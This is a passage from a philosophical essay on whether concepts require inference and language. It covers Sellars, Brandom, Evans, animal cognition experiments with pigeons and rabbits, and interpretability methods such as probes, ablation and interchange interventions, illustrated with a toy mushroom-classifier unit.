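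Fodor and Lepore say that nobody has explained how mere training could lead to learning in a creature that doesn't already have a mind. Sellars's account also relies on adults who already have concepts, so it can't explain where the first speakers got theirs. Brandom's 2007 paper doesn't answer this objection either.

But the objection concerns the link between concepts and language, and the argument about labels and descriptions includes no claims about language. A child who can't yet speak might conclude from a noise in the hall that her father is home, and crawl to the door. If she can reason this way, some of her states serve as premises, and she could use them to learn her first words. Sellars and Brandom would resist this because they think reasoning is a social practice. Someone else could accept their requirement that concepts serve as premises and still agree with Fodor that thought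 comes before language.

Fodor would go further, since he held that a creature could in principle have just one concept. If so, a concept need not be able to serve as a premise. But how would a creature whose only concept was *red* differ from the parrot? The parrot's squawk may well satisfy Fodor's condition of asymmetric dependence, because anything else that sets it off, such as an orange toy at dusk, does so only because red things do. Fodor could reasonably answer that the squawk is not a concept because it isn't a symbol that the parrot thinks with, but it is hard to see what thinking with a symbol could be if the creature could never draw any conclusion from it.

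## From causing an effect to supporting an inference

The requirement that a concept must be able to serve as a premise asks for very little or a great deal, depending on what serving as a premise involves. When a forager decides that a mushroom is poisonous, her decision has effects, as U's firing does. But the effects also vary with her other beliefs and wishes, they make sense in view of what she has decided, and if a friend asks why she threw the mushroom away, she can tell him. A creature or a machine might do some of these things and not others, so it helps to separate six grades:

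| Grade | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Effect | The state makes some difference to what happens later | A unit fires, and the activations in the next layer change |
| 2. Trigger | The state brings about one fixed effect, whatever other states the system is in | A unit fires, and a mechanical arm sweeps the mushroom into a bin |
| 3. Combination | The state joins with various other states to bring about various effects | The forager throws the mushroom away, or keeps it if she has rats to kill |
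| 4. Fit | Those effects suit the state's content, including what the content rules out | She expects the rats to die, and drops her plan to fry the mushroom for supper |
| 5. Reason | The subject treats the state as a reason for the conclusion | She takes the fact that it is poisonous to show that nobody should eat it |
| 6. Answerability | Other people can ask the subject to defend the conclusion or withdraw it | Her friend says the mushroom is harmless, and she has to find it in a field guide or back down |

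Unlike a trigger, which has the same effect whatever else is present, a premise contributes to different conclusions depending on what it is combined with. "It's raining" is a reason to take an umbrella if you want to stay dry, a reason to leave it at home if you want to test a new raincoat, and no reason to do either if you plan to stay home.

Treating something as a reason usually goes with being answerable for it, but either can occur without the other. A woman who has lived alone on an island since infancy might treat a dark cloud as a reason to find shelter, although nobody is there to question her. A man who signs a contract without reading it is answerable for its terms, but he can't treat them as reasons for anything because he doesn't know what they are.

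On some theories of content, a state can represent something even if all it does is trigger a response. The state in Dretske's rat causes the rat to press a bar, and the frog's visual state causes the frog to snap. According to Dretske, Millikan and Neander, such states can have content and be false if they have the right history, though Ramsey would call them mere receptors. But these are theories of representation, and someone who accepts one of them can still think that a concept requires more.

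### Cheap combinations

In an ordinary thermostat, the bend in the metal strip already combines with the dial setting in a modest way. When the room is at 65 degrees, the bend turns on the furnace if the dial is set to 70 but not if it is set to 60. These effects even fit what the bend might represent, since the furnace should run when the room is colder than its owner wants. Brandom denies that thermostats apply concepts, so he must require either more varied combinations or a higher grade.

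Nearly every unit in a neural network does at least as much as the thermostat. Suppose a later unit adds U's activation to that of another unit, S, and fires only if the total is more than 1.5. If U and S each have an activation of 1 when they fire, U sets off the later unit only when S is firing too. U's effect then depends on another state, but this dependence is ordinary arithmetic and is almost no evidence that U represents a concept.

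A state's effects are stronger evidence that it represents a particular content when they fit that content across many combinations of other states. Suppose whether a state produces some output depends on *n* other states, each of which can be on or off. Those states have 2ⁿ combinations, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible patterns of output. With one other state there are four patterns, and a device wired at random would have a one in four chance of matching the pattern the content requires. With three other states there are 256 patterns, and with five there are more than four billion. A good fit across all 32 combinations of five states is therefore unlikely to be luck.

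U could still fit two contents at once, poison and a red cap. As described so far, U is a trigger, because its firing always moves the output towards "poisonous". But suppose a larger network takes requests, and someone asks it for a mushroom to kill rats with. If U represents poison, its firing should make the network offer the mushroom that set it off. If the request is for a brown mushroom to paint, and U represents a red cap, its firing should count against the mushroom. Neither request alone would show which content U has, because the network might treat red caps as a sign of poison, or poison as a sign of red caps. We would also need requests in which the two don't go together, such as one from someone who says the red-capped mushrooms in his wood are harmless.

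### Rules that speakers never reason from

English speakers accept "The child seems to be sleeping" and reject "The child seems sleeping", but few can say what is wrong with the second sentence. Many linguists explain this by supposing that a speaker's brain stores rules of grammar that she never consciously learned. In 1978 Stephen Stich argued that she does not believe these rules. He called the states that store them subdoxastic, meaning below the level of belief.

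Stich's two reasons were that speakers can't report the rules and can't use them in reasoning about anything else. Suppose a linguist's brain stores a certain rule, and she believes that if English has this rule, then Noam Chomsky's theory of grammar is mistaken. If she believed that English has the rule, she could conclude that the theory is mistaken. But the stored rule never leads her to this conclusion. It affects her judgments about sentences and very little else.

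This state is far more than a trigger, because it combines with other rules, with the meanings of words and with whatever sentence she is hearing, and helps to produce correct judgments about sentences nobody has uttered before. It meets the standards of combination and fit very well, as long as the subject is grammar. Stich's example therefore shows that we should ask how widely a state combines, as well as whether it combines. He requires a belief to be able to combine with almost any other belief, whatever the other belief is about.

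This isolation is a matter of degree. People also fail to connect some of their beliefs. A doctor may know that a drug causes drowsiness and still take it before driving home. She could make the connection if somebody pointed it out, but pointing out the conditional about Chomsky doesn't help the linguist. Stich's distinction seems secure for cases like the linguist's, even if there is no exact point at which a state becomes too isolated to be a belief.

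### Recombining and thinking ahead

In 1981, Gareth Evans similarly compared a man who believes that some food is poisonous with a rat that has learned to avoid it. The rat's state leads it only to avoid the food. The man might avoid the food too, but he might also give it to an enemy, hide it from his children, or eat it if he wanted to die. Evans thought that a belief can serve many different projects and affects each of them only in combination with other beliefs.

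He added a condition on the structure of thoughts in *The Varieties of Reference*, which appeared in 1982, after his death. He called it the Generality Constraint:

1. If someone can think that *a* is F, and has a concept of being G, she can think that *a* is G.
2. If she can think that *a* is F, and can think about *b*, she can think that *b* is F.

Someone who can think about each of five mushrooms and has four concepts that apply to mushrooms can have 20 different thoughts, each using two of these nine abilities. Evans made an exception for combinations that make no sense, such as the thought that a number is poisonous. On Evans's view, a creature that could classify one mushroom as poisonous but could not even wonder whether another was poisonous would have no concept of poison.

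The constraint helps to explain how inference is possible, although it isn't stated in terms of inference. The forager can reason that this mushroom is poisonous, that nothing poisonous should go in the soup, and therefore that this mushroom shouldn't go in the soup. Her inference is good because the same concept, poisonous, occurs in both premises. If her response to the mushroom were a single undivided state that shared no part with her thoughts about other poisonous things, nothing in it would connect it to her rule about soup.

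Elisabeth Camp argued in 2009 that having concepts requires stimulus-independence as well as the ability to recombine representations. Stimulus-independence is the ability to call up a representation when nothing in the surroundings prompts it. For example, a forager at home in January can think about where the poisonous mushrooms grew last autumn and plan a different route. An animal without this ability might still represent many objects as having many properties, but only when the objects were in front of it. It would have little use for its ability to recombine, since its surroundings would determine which combinations it formed. Camp connects stimulus-independence with reasoning about means and ends, because someone who wants what she doesn't have must think about something that isn't there.

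U meets neither condition. It fires only when a photograph comes in, and nothing so far suggests that it is part of a larger state whose other parts pick out the mushroom. But Camp treats stimulus-independence as a matter of degree and doesn't think it requires a language. Evans doesn't mention language in his constraint either.

### Taking something as a reason

A state could combine with others in all the right ways without the person who has it treating it as a reason. Paul Boghossian argued in 2014 that to infer something, a person must take her premises to support her conclusion and draw the conclusion because of this. He wanted to distinguish inferring that the streets are wet from simply having the thought of wet streets occur to one after the thought of rain.

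If taking the premises to support the conclusion is a further belief that a thinker must add to her premises, we face Lewis Carroll's regress again, as Boghossian was aware. One way to avoid it is to say that she treats a premise as a reason if she is disposed to give up the conclusion when she stops believing the premise, or when she learns that the premise doesn't support the conclusion. An advantage of this account is that a creature without words might be able to do at least the first.

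Brandom's minimal sense of rationality requires little more than this, but concepts in his demanding sense require answerability. He sets the highest standard of the philosophers discussed here, and his standard most obviously requires a language.

### Pictures with people in them

Trained animals provide a test of the scale, because they can learn difficult categories without having words for them. In 1964 Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland showed five pigeons photographs from a collection of more than 1,200, about half of which showed at least one person. The people could be near or far, clothed or naked, or half hidden. Pecking a key sometimes brought food if the photograph included a person, but never if it didn't.

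The pigeons learned to peck mainly when they saw a person. Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976) report that the birds in the 1964 experiment learned "rapidly and well" and also responded correctly to pictures they had never seen, so they can't have been relying only on their memory of particular photographs. Other researchers have confirmed the result and found that pigeons still made the distinction when the pictures were upside down. Pigeons could also choose correctly between two pictures that were identical except that one had a person in it, so they probably weren't responding only to things that tend to surround people, such as houses and lawns.

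The property the pigeons were responding to is less clear. Cook, Wright and Drachman (2013) think pigeons probably reduce such categories to a few visual features. If so, a pigeon might respond to a scarecrow as it does to a farmer, and whether that would be a mistake depends on the theory of content we accept. According to a chapter of *Avian Visual Cognition*, pigeons readily group things that look alike, as people do, but can't give the members of a group a common name.

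Whatever the pigeons' state represents, the experiment gives evidence only that it triggers pecking. The birds saw a person and pecked, and they had no opportunity to use the classification in any other way. Hunger affects everything a pigeon does for food, so even if the state combines with hunger, since a pigeon that has eaten enough may not peck, we learn little from this about its response to people in particular.

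Association explains these results quite well. Food strengthened the connection between certain visual features and pecking, and new photographs of people had enough of those features to trigger the same response. This leaves open which features the birds used, but we can explain what they did without supposing that they drew a conclusion as well as responding.

### Forty pictures of trees

Herrnstein came to think that a concept requires more. *A New Approach to the Formation of Equivalence Classes in Pigeons* (Jitsumori, Siemann and colleagues, 2002) describes the criterion he proposed in 1990. If an animal has a true concept, what it learns about some members of a category should spread to the others, and further than the similarity between them can explain.

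William Vaughan had already published an experiment that comes close to this test. In the study, reported in 1988, he divided 40 slides of trees into two arbitrary sets of 20, so a slide's appearance gave no clue to its set. Pigeons got food for pecking at slides in one set but not the other. Once the pigeons had learned this, he reversed the arrangement, then did so many more times. Eventually a pigeon needed to see only a few slides after a reversal before it changed its response to the rest.

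Suppose pecking at slides 1 to 20 produced food yesterday, and pecking at slides 21 to 40 produces food today. The pigeon pecks at slides 3 and 8 and gets nothing, then pecks at slide 25 and gets food. When slide 14 appears for the first time today, the pigeon doesn't peck at it, although it did yesterday. The effect of seeing slide 14 therefore depends on another state of the pigeon, which carries information about what happened with slides 3, 8 and 25. This is combination, though with only one other state and two possible effects.

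It is harder to say whether the pigeon's transitions fit a content. The bird moves from "slide 3 brings no food today" to "slide 14 brings no food today", if we can put it that way, and this is a good inference in Vaughan's laboratory. But these slides form a set only because they bring food at the same times. The pigeon is in much the same position as the owner of the grivey wand, whose few conclusions only repeated the conditions for applying the label. Vaughan's result would be stronger evidence of fit if the birds could also conclude something new about the other slides, for instance that they marked places where water was hidden.

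Association can explain this result too, but in a more complicated way. Over many reversals, each slide could have become a signal for the other 19 in its set, which would require 40 × 19 = 760 links. A simpler explanation is that each slide became linked to one of two internal states, one for each set, and that the bird remembered which state had recently been paired with food. This would require only 40 links and one memory.

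Other experiments support the idea of a shared internal state, which psychologists call common coding. Jitsumori and colleagues describe one design by Urcuioli, Zentall and others:

| Stage | What the pigeon learns or does |
|---|---|
| First training | After A1 or B1, choose C1; after A2 or B2, choose C2 |
| Second training | After A1, choose D1; after A2, choose D2 |
| Test | After B1, the pigeon tends to choose D1; after B2, it tends to choose D2 |

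Nobody trained the pigeons to choose D1 after B1. A1 and B1 seem to have come to share an internal state, so what the birds later learned about one carried over to the other. An associative explanation may well be true: both patterns reminded the birds of C1, and this reminder became connected with D1 during the second training. But a state that several things can produce, and that can acquire new effects for all of them at once, is much more like a premise than a separate habit for each picture would be.

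Jitsumori and colleagues tested a longer chain. They arbitrarily divided eight patterns, each made of 13 or 14 lights in a five-by-five grid, into two sets of four. They used repeated reversals to teach four pigeons that A and B in each set changed value together, and then that C and D did. One bird took 17 reversals to complete the first stage and nine to complete the second. The researchers then connected A with C and B with D, but never A with D or B with C.

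To test whether the birds had made the missing connection between A and D, the researchers reversed the value of the A patterns and mixed in unrewarded choices between the D patterns. They then repeated the test with the opposite values. A bird that went by the last reward it had received for D would be right in one session and wrong in the other, averaging about 50%, the same as a bird that guessed. A bird that carried the reversal from A over to D would score close to 100%. Two of the four pigeons each made one of the two missing connections, and the other two made neither. These two successes out of a possible eight suggest that pigeons can sometimes extend what they have learned along a chain, but not that they do so readily.

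Language seems to matter more in a different kind of test. An animal learns to choose B when it sees A, and C when it sees B. The experimenter then checks whether, without further training, it will choose A when it sees B, or C when it sees A. According to Jitsumori and colleagues, people with language usually pass all such tests, while young children and adults whose language isn't fully developed tend to fail some of them at first. Pigeons generally fail, the results for monkeys and chimpanzees are mixed, and a sea lion has done better.

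But an animal can fail such a test without reasoning badly. A fire should set off a smoke alarm, but nobody should expect a fire whenever someone tests the alarm. Likewise, learning "if A, choose B" gives an animal no good reason to accept "if B, choose A". People may pass partly because they guess that the experimenter wants them to group the pictures. Going from A to C by way of B is more like a good inference, and two of the pigeons seem to have done this.

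### The rat that leaps at triangles

An associative explanation of an animal's behavior is a reason to deny that the animal makes inferences only if association and inference exclude each other. Sellars eventually held that they don't. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* he had claimed that all awareness of sorts and facts is "a linguistic affair", but he later qualified this claim to take account of animals, as O'Shea (2017) points out in *'Psychological Nominalism' and the Given, from Abstract Entities to Animal Minds*. Sellars set out his later view in *Mental events* (1981).

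His example there was a rat that had learned to leap at panels painted with triangles. According to Akagi (2009), in *Sellars on Functionalism and Normativity*, Sellars thought that leaping at triangles, even without error, wouldn't give the rat even the most primitive concept of a triangle. The rat would also need a tendency to move from the state that triangles produce to another state that represented the thing, in some primitive way, as three-sided or as having pointed edges. This is a requirement of fit, and the rat could meet it without knowing any words.

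Sellars called inferences of this kind Humean, after David Hume, who tried to explain much of our thinking by the association of ideas. He contrasted them with Aristotelian inferences, which use logical vocabulary:

| Humean | Aristotelian |
|---|---|
| Smoke here. Fire nearby. | If there is smoke anywhere, there is fire near it. There is smoke here. So there is fire nearby. |

An animal that makes only Humean inferences has no state that represents the general rule. When it detects smoke, it comes to represent a fire, much as Brandom's reasoner infers thunder from lightning without an "if-then" premise. People make Humean inferences and also inferences that use a represented rule.

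The obvious worry is that "Humean inference" is just one event regularly following another. A falling stone also goes through a regular series of states, and nobody thinks it is making inferences. Akagi finds Sellars's answer in Sellars's own earlier idea of pattern-governed behaviour, which is behaviour that shows a pattern because something selected for that pattern. Natural selection did this with the dances bees use to direct one another to food, whereas nothing selects for the way a stone accelerates.

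Sellars thought that behaviour of this sort falls under rules that state how something ought to be, such as the rule that clocks ought to strike on the quarter hour. People can obey a rule that tells them what to do only if they understand it, but a clock can conform to its rule or fail to without understanding anything. Similarly, the animal's step from smoke to fire can be correct or incorrect, because evolution or learning has preserved it for leading to fires. This would separate behaviour that is correct by a rule from behaviour that merely happens to fit one. It also makes inference depend on history, so a Swampman who ran from smoke would not be inferring anything until he had learned from experience.

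Sellars also holds that an animal's state represents something only if it is part of a system by which the animal maps its surroundings and locates itself and its behaviour on the map. According to Akagi, this requires the state to have a structure similar to that of the place it maps, and to work with other states and the animal's movements as a strategy for finding things. A rat that could only leap whenever a triangle appeared would have no such strategy.

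A map also shows how a state could characterise an object without being a sentence. On a road map, a circle's position can stand for a particular city while its size gives the city's population. O'Shea, in *Historical Reflections on Wilfrid Sellars (1912–89) on Thought and Representation*, describes Sellars's written version of this idea, a language without predicates called Jumblese. In it, the name "Tom" written with wide spaces between its letters might mean that Tom is big, and the name of a square written in bold might mean that the square is blue. Sellars thought that referring to a thing and characterising it are different functions, but that they don't need separate symbols.

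This suggests that animals could meet a limited version of Evans's constraint. A map that can show any of ten cities at any of four sizes can represent 40 facts about their populations without words. But it can't represent that every city is large, or that some city or other is. To do that, it would need something that works like the words "every" and "some", and Sellars agreed that having subjects and predicates makes such things possible.

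Fit also requires a state to exclude what its content rules out, and maps can do some of this without a word for "not". If an animal marks its burrow in one place on its map, moving the mark to another place removes it from the first. In a 1960 paper, Sellars imagined a robot that records what it detects on a tape. If thunder has always followed lightning, the robot prints a general sentence saying so, and its wiring cancels that sentence when it records lightning without thunder. The robot's general sentences go beyond Humean inference, but its wiring cancels them without the robot printing a further sentence stating that the two records conflict.

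### The rabbit's map

In *The Role of Picturing in Sellars's Practical Philosophy*, Koons and Sachs (2022) develop this account and apply it to action. They start with a system that goes into a different state in response to each of several things. They argue that these states don't represent anything as being a certain way until perception produces them and they lead to one another and to action.

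Their main example is a rabbit with an internal map. When it reaches a certain landmark, it updates its position on the map, and this changes what it is ready to do next. If a predator appears, the rabbit runs toward shelter. If it is hungry, it goes toward the berry bush. The state that represents the rabbit as being at the landmark combines with danger or hunger to produce different movements, and each movement is right only if the rabbit really is at the landmark.

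On this view, the rabbit needs no further premise that hungry rabbits should go to bushes. Koons and Sachs think people and animals can pass directly from representing a situation to acting on it, as when someone sees an angry hippopotamus and runs. They extend Sellars and Brandom's view of lightning and thunder to action.

Some of Koons and Sachs's other examples are less convincing. They say that a prairie dog's alarm call represents a predator as a threat, because predators cause the call and other prairie dogs take cover when they hear it. But if the listeners always take cover, the state the call produces in them may only trigger that response. Koons and Sachs use "Humean inference" for both cases like this one and the rabbit, although the rabbit does much more. They argue that a state gets its content from a web of transitions. This supports the rabbit example better than the prairie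 dog example, unless the prairie dog's response also depends on, say, how far it is from its burrow.

The rabbit is only an illustration, but there is evidence that some animals use maps. Koons and Sachs trace Sellars's idea to the psychologist Edward Tolman, who studied how rats learn mazes. Tolman concluded in 1948 that a rat has a cognitive map of where it is in relation to its goal, and doesn't just learn a series of responses to stimuli. If he was right, laboratory rats can do much more than learn to leap at triangles.

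Animals can also correct their maps. Koons and Sachs imagine a driver, Isabella, who thinks that Chicago is south of Urbana. She drives south from Urbana and doesn't reach Chicago, which gives her a practical reason to revise her view. A rabbit that finds no berries where its map shows a bush has a similar reason to revise its map. A bird that eats a monarch butterfly learns from the foul taste to avoid monarchs.

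But Koons and Sachs deny that the bird broke a rule by eating the butterfly in the way a person does by inferring that something is a mammal because it is a fish. Other people can tell him that the inference is bad and explain why, even if it never harms him. To do so they need a metalanguage, a language for talking about language, so that they can discuss the step from "fish" to "mammal" as well as fish. In Akagi's terms, animals can infer in accordance with rules but can't make inferences about those rules.

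Koons and Sachs don't think this difference requires a different process in the head. A dog and its owner might both see smoke and expect fire by association. On their view, the owner's association has conceptual content because she can state the rule behind it, defend it, and give up her conclusion when someone tells her that the smoke is only steam.

Some animals may have a limited way of testing their own conclusions. Koons and Sachs cite the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who thinks that a chimpanzee can imagine what would happen if she pulled hard on a stick, and that a squirrel can imagine a jump before deciding that the branch is too far away. Such animals would partly meet Camp's demand for stimulus-independence. They might also treat something as a reason in a weak sense, if they gave up a plan because of what they had imagined. Koons and Sachs reply that the animals still wouldn't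 represent the step from one thought to the next as a step, so they couldn't ask whether it was a good one.

### How much of this needs a language?

Combination and fit don't require a language. The rabbit's state guides different actions on different occasions, and the actions make sense given where the rabbit is. The evidence from pigeons is weaker, and most of it concerns combination. That may be because pigeons can't do more or because researchers haven't given them the chance, but neither explanation would show that an animal needs words to do better.

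Treating something as a reason requires a language only if it means judging that one thing supports another. To make that judgment, a creature has to represent both things and the relation between them, and it is hard to see how it could do this without something like sentences. If treating something as a reason only means giving up a conclusion when the ground for it is lost, a chimpanzee might manage it. Answerability, however, requires the subject to understand a challenge and respond to it, and nobody has explained how animals could do this without at least a simple language.

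A language also makes it possible to draw more conclusions. Koons and Sachs mention the inference from being an electron to having a negative charge, which no rabbit could make. So a particular concept may require a language even if concepts in general don't. A rabbit might classify a plant as something that makes it ill, and use this to decide what to eat and where to look for food. It couldn't conclude that someone who had eaten the plant needed a doctor. Whether the rabbit has a concept of poison depends partly on how many of our conclusions it must share, which Brandom's theory leaves open.

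The argument from labels and descriptions supports a requirement of fit. According to that argument, a classification describes something only if it informs whoever makes it. The rabbit's classification of its position meets this condition because it changes what the rabbit expects and does. The argument does not require the rabbit to justify its classification to other rabbits. Sellars was willing to call this a primitive concept, while Koons and Sachs call animals with the same abilities "non-concept-using". They disagree mainly about the word "concept", since both sides hold that such animals have representations and that people can do more with theirs.

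Brandom could object that the rabbit's states only resemble premises, because a rabbit that heads the wrong way goes hungry but hasn't reasoned badly. Sellars would reply that if selection or learning preserved the rabbit's transitions because they led to berries, a transition that leads away from berries fails to do what it was preserved for. Teleosemantic theories explain how a state can be false in the same way. A philosopher who accepts that a history of selection can make a frog's state false therefore has little reason to insist that only a speaker can draw a bad conclusion, though one who thinks such histories can't make anything correct or incorrect will have to reject both explanations.

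## Testing whether a network feature carries, uses and can misstate information

Nobody can redraw the map inside a rabbit's head to see where the rabbit then runs. Researchers can do the equivalent with an artificial network, because they can record every activation, change any of them and run the network again. Harding uses this access to turn conditions that many philosophers place on representation into experiments. She divides a network into an upstream part, which turns an input *s* into a list of activations *h*, and a downstream part, which turns *h* into an output. She also assumes a task, meaning a set of inputs and a way of scoring the outputs. She proposes that the activations represent a property Z, such as whether a mushroom is poisonous, if they meet three criteria:

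1. Information: the activations carry information about Z.
2. Use: the network uses that information to perform the task.
3. Misrepresentation: the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent Z.

Harding regards these tests as building blocks for a theory of representation, not a complete theory. She wants philosophers who disagree about functions, as Millikan and Neander do, to be able to adopt the same tests. U is a good trial case because we know exactly how it responds to the 1,000 photographs. We will assume for simplicity that the network's classification depends only on U, so it labels the 230 red-capped mushrooms poisonous and the other 770 edible.

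### A probe's loss as a measure of information

Harding tests for information with a probe. Given the activations for a photograph, the probe outputs a probability that the mushroom is poisonous. Its loss on that photograph is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct label. A probe that gives the correct label a probability of one half loses 1 bit, and one that is confidently wrong loses much more. Let L be the probe's average loss on photographs outside its training set. Apart from sampling error, L can't be lower than the uncertainty about Z that remains once we know *h*, so

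I(Z; *h*) ≥ H(Z) − L

A successful probe, one whose loss is below some threshold, therefore puts a lower bound on the mutual information between the property and the activations. Suppose a probe that sees only U gives poison a probability of 0.7 when U fires and 0.05 when it doesn't. Its average loss on the mushrooms is 0.27 bits. The uncertainty about poison was 0.72 bits before we looked at U, so U must carry at least 0.45 bits of information about poison. The true figure is 0.49 bits, which the bound would equal if the probe's probabilities were the actual proportions, 190/230 and 10/770.

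A failed probe proves much less, because the activations may carry no information about the property, or the probe may have had too few examples or the wrong form to extract it. Harding thinks that success on new inputs is also a sign that the correlation isn't a coincidence, but this depends on where the new inputs come from. If all the photographs come from a wood where red-capped mushrooms happen to grow on moss, a probe that detects moss from U will succeed on the new photographs too.

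Even a perfect probe would not show whether the network uses the information. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) discusses a language model that refuses some requests. If a probe can predict refusals from one layer's activations, researchers can conclude that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes or represents it. Something in an earlier layer might affect both the activations and the refusals. The paper also mentions cases in which a linear probe was accurate, but pushing the activations in the direction it found didn't reliably change the model's behaviour.

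### Removing the information

Harding's test for use is to remove the information and see whether performance falls. This is hard because we know exactly what arithmetic the downstream part performs on *h*, but not which of its operations amount to reading off a property such as poison. Harding therefore uses probes as stand-ins for the downstream part. A probe has to resemble that part in relevant ways, and she provisionally suggests two requirements. The probe should be linear, because there is some evidence that networks read many properties linearly, and no smaller probe of the same type should do equally well.

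What Harding calls an "ablate" intervention, *a*, changes the activations in a way that meets two conditions. For every successful stand-in probe *g* for the property Z,

H(*g*(*a*(*h*))) > H(*g*(*h*))

This means that every such probe becomes less certain about Z. For every successful stand-in probe *k* for any other property,

D(*k*(*h*) ‖ *k*(*a*(*h*))) ≈ 0

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another and is 0 when they are identical. Harding calls this second condition the control condition. It ensures that the intervention does not change other information.

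The network uses the information about Z if removing it, with an ablate intervention, makes the network's output worse in an expected way. Suppose a language model has to continue "the man with the children" and gives "is" a 99% probability and "are" 1%. If we remove the information about whether the subject is singular, both probabilities should move towards 50%. If the model instead switched to 99% "was" and 1% "were", its score might fall just as far, but this wouldn't show that it had been using information about number.

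The most obvious way to remove U's information about poison is to hold its activation at 0. Suppose that U's activation is 1 when it fires and 0 when it doesn't. The best linear probe for poison then gives these readings:

| U's activation | Probability of poison | Entropy of the reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (U fires) | 0.83 | 0.67 bits |
| 0 (U is silent, or we hold it at 0) | 0.01 | 0.10 bits |
| 0.74 (we hold it there) | 0.50 | 1 bit |

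Holding U at 0 changes the probe's output for the 230 red-capped mushrooms from fairly confident that they are poisonous to almost certain that they are edible. Because the probe becomes more certain, this is not an ablate intervention. The network's accuracy falls from 95% to 80% because the downstream part receives false information rather than none. Holding U at 0.74 makes the probe as uncertain as it can be. If the downstream part weighs U as the probe does, the network's accuracy then falls to chance level, about 50%.

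U therefore seems to meet the criterion of use, but the intervention fails the control condition. A probe for red caps gives the same reading whenever U has the same activation, so it can't distinguish red-capped mushrooms from the rest once we hold U at 0.74 for every photograph. Its reading must therefore have changed for at least one of the two groups. No intervention on U can remove its information about poison while preserving its information about cap colour, because a single number carries both.

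A layer with hundreds of units offers a better chance of separating two properties. One common method is to train a linear probe for a property, subtract the part of the activations that lies in the direction the probe reads, and repeat until no linear probe succeeds. Suppose a layer has two units with activations (3, 4), and a probe for poison reads the direction (1, 0). Subtracting that direction leaves (0, 4), so the probe now reads 0. But a probe for cap colour that reads the direction (0.6, 0.8) would drop from 5 to 3.2. The method therefore meets the control condition only for properties whose directions are at right angles to the one it removes. Harding adds that a non-linear probe can sometimes still recover the removed property.

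No experiment can check every other property. Harding suggests checking those that appear in a plausible explanation of how the network works, and comparing each intervention with random changes of the same size. She treats the ideal interventions as a standard that real experiments approach more or less closely, so evidence that a network represents something is also a matter of degree.

### Correcting the information

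Harding's third test changes what the activations indicate instead of removing it. A "modify" intervention moves the reading of every successful stand-in probe towards a chosen label, such as "edible", and leaves readings of other properties roughly as they were. A "correct" intervention does this with the true label. If correcting the activations for an input improves the output in an expected way, the original activations misrepresented the property for that input.

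Harding illustrates this with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Suppose that BERT, after further training to judge grammar, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suspects that it made this mistake because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, she changes the activations until the probes classify the word as a noun. If her explanation is right, BERT should now assign a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical.

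U passes this test for poison. When we set its activation to 0 for the 40 edible mushrooms that made it fire, and to 1 for the ten poisonous mushrooms that it missed, we correct all 50 of the network's mistakes. By Harding's definition, U therefore misrepresented poison 50 times.

But U can also pass the test as a representation of red caps. Suppose U fires because a brown edible mushroom has a red leaf on it. The cap isn't red, so setting U to 0 corrects the error about cap colour, and it also corrects the network's verdict. If the brown mushroom is poisonous, the same change makes the verdict wrong, where before it was right by luck. This isn't decisive evidence against U representing red caps, since Harding says only that misrepresentation typically makes performance worse.

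Harding accepts that when we can't control for one property while changing another, there may be no fact of the matter about which of them the activations represent. One possible solution is to test only on inputs where only one of the two properties is present. The table has 50 such photographs, and U fires for the 40 edible mushrooms and none of the ten poisonous ones. This confirms the undisputed point that U responds to cap colour, but someone who accepts Millikan's theory can still say that U represents poison and is wrong about all 50.

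### Swapping activations between inputs

Each of these tests examines one property, but an explanation of how a network performs a task usually involves several that interact. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, connect the three criteria to a method for testing such explanations. Their main example is a puzzle with two pairs of pictures. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one pair matches. People and chimpanzees can learn to solve it, but pigeons haven't shown that they can.

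One algorithm for this puzzle has two intermediate variables. B₁ records whether the first pair matches, B₂ records whether the second does, and the answer is "yes" if B₁ and B₂ have the same value. A trained network might solve the puzzle in this way or in some other way. Researchers can investigate with an interchange intervention:

1. They run the network on a base input, for example circle and square, star and star. The first pair doesn't match and the second does, so the answer is "no".
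2. They run it on a source input whose first pair is moon and moon, and record the activations that they think correspond to B₁.
3. They run the base input again, but replace those activations with the ones from the source.
4. They make the same swap in the algorithm. B₁ now has the value "match", as B₂ does, so the answer should change to "yes".

The proportion of such swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same answer is the interchange intervention accuracy. If they agreed for every intervention on the algorithm's variables, the algorithm would be a causal abstraction of the network. In symbols, this requires

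τ(Run(network after intervention *i*)) = Run(algorithm after intervention ω(*i*))

where τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm and ω translates interventions on one into interventions on the other. We get the same result whether we intervene on the network and translate the outcome, or translate the intervention and carry it out on the algorithm.

In a small network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand, the translation is simple. One unit computes the first number minus the second, another computes the second minus the first, and both replace negative results with 0. The units have equal activations exactly when the numbers match, so together they correspond to B₁. The translation is less simple in trained networks. In earlier work on a network that had learned the puzzle, Geiger and others found no groups of units that corresponded to the variables, but they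 did find a match after rotating the activation space, which lets each variable correspond to a direction that spans many units.

B₂ meets all three of Harding's criteria. It carries information about whether the second pair matches, and the algorithm uses that information to reach its answer. If we set B₂ to "no match" when the pictures do match, the answer will be wrong. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the corresponding part of the network inherits this content from its causal role, assuming that the inputs and outputs already have content.

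We can apply the same method to U. One algorithm determines whether a mushroom is poisonous and reports the result. Another determines whether the cap is red and reports "poisonous" if it is. If we copy U's activation from a randomly chosen photograph into the run for another, the network's new verdict depends on whether the photograph we copied from shows a red cap. The second algorithm predicts the result of every swap, while the first predicts 95% of them.

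If we always preferred the algorithm that best matches the network, U would represent red caps and would have made no mistakes on the photographs. Geiger and colleagues recognize that whenever a network seems to get something wrong, we can write an algorithm that includes the mistake and matches the network better. To say that the network misrepresents something, we have to prefer an algorithm that matches it less well, perhaps because that algorithm is simpler or because the larger system tends to correct departures from it. This is a new form of the disjunction problem, and neither reason obviously solves it for U. The rule about red caps is as simple as the rule about poison, and if training has ended, nothing corrects the network any more.

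Harding has a further worry about swaps. A swap shows what the output would have been if the activations had been those produced by a different input. To treat this as a correction, we must assume that those activations represented the other input correctly. If a researcher took "poisonous" activations from one of the 40 edible mushrooms that made U fire, she would copy a mistake.

### Probes that do the work themselves

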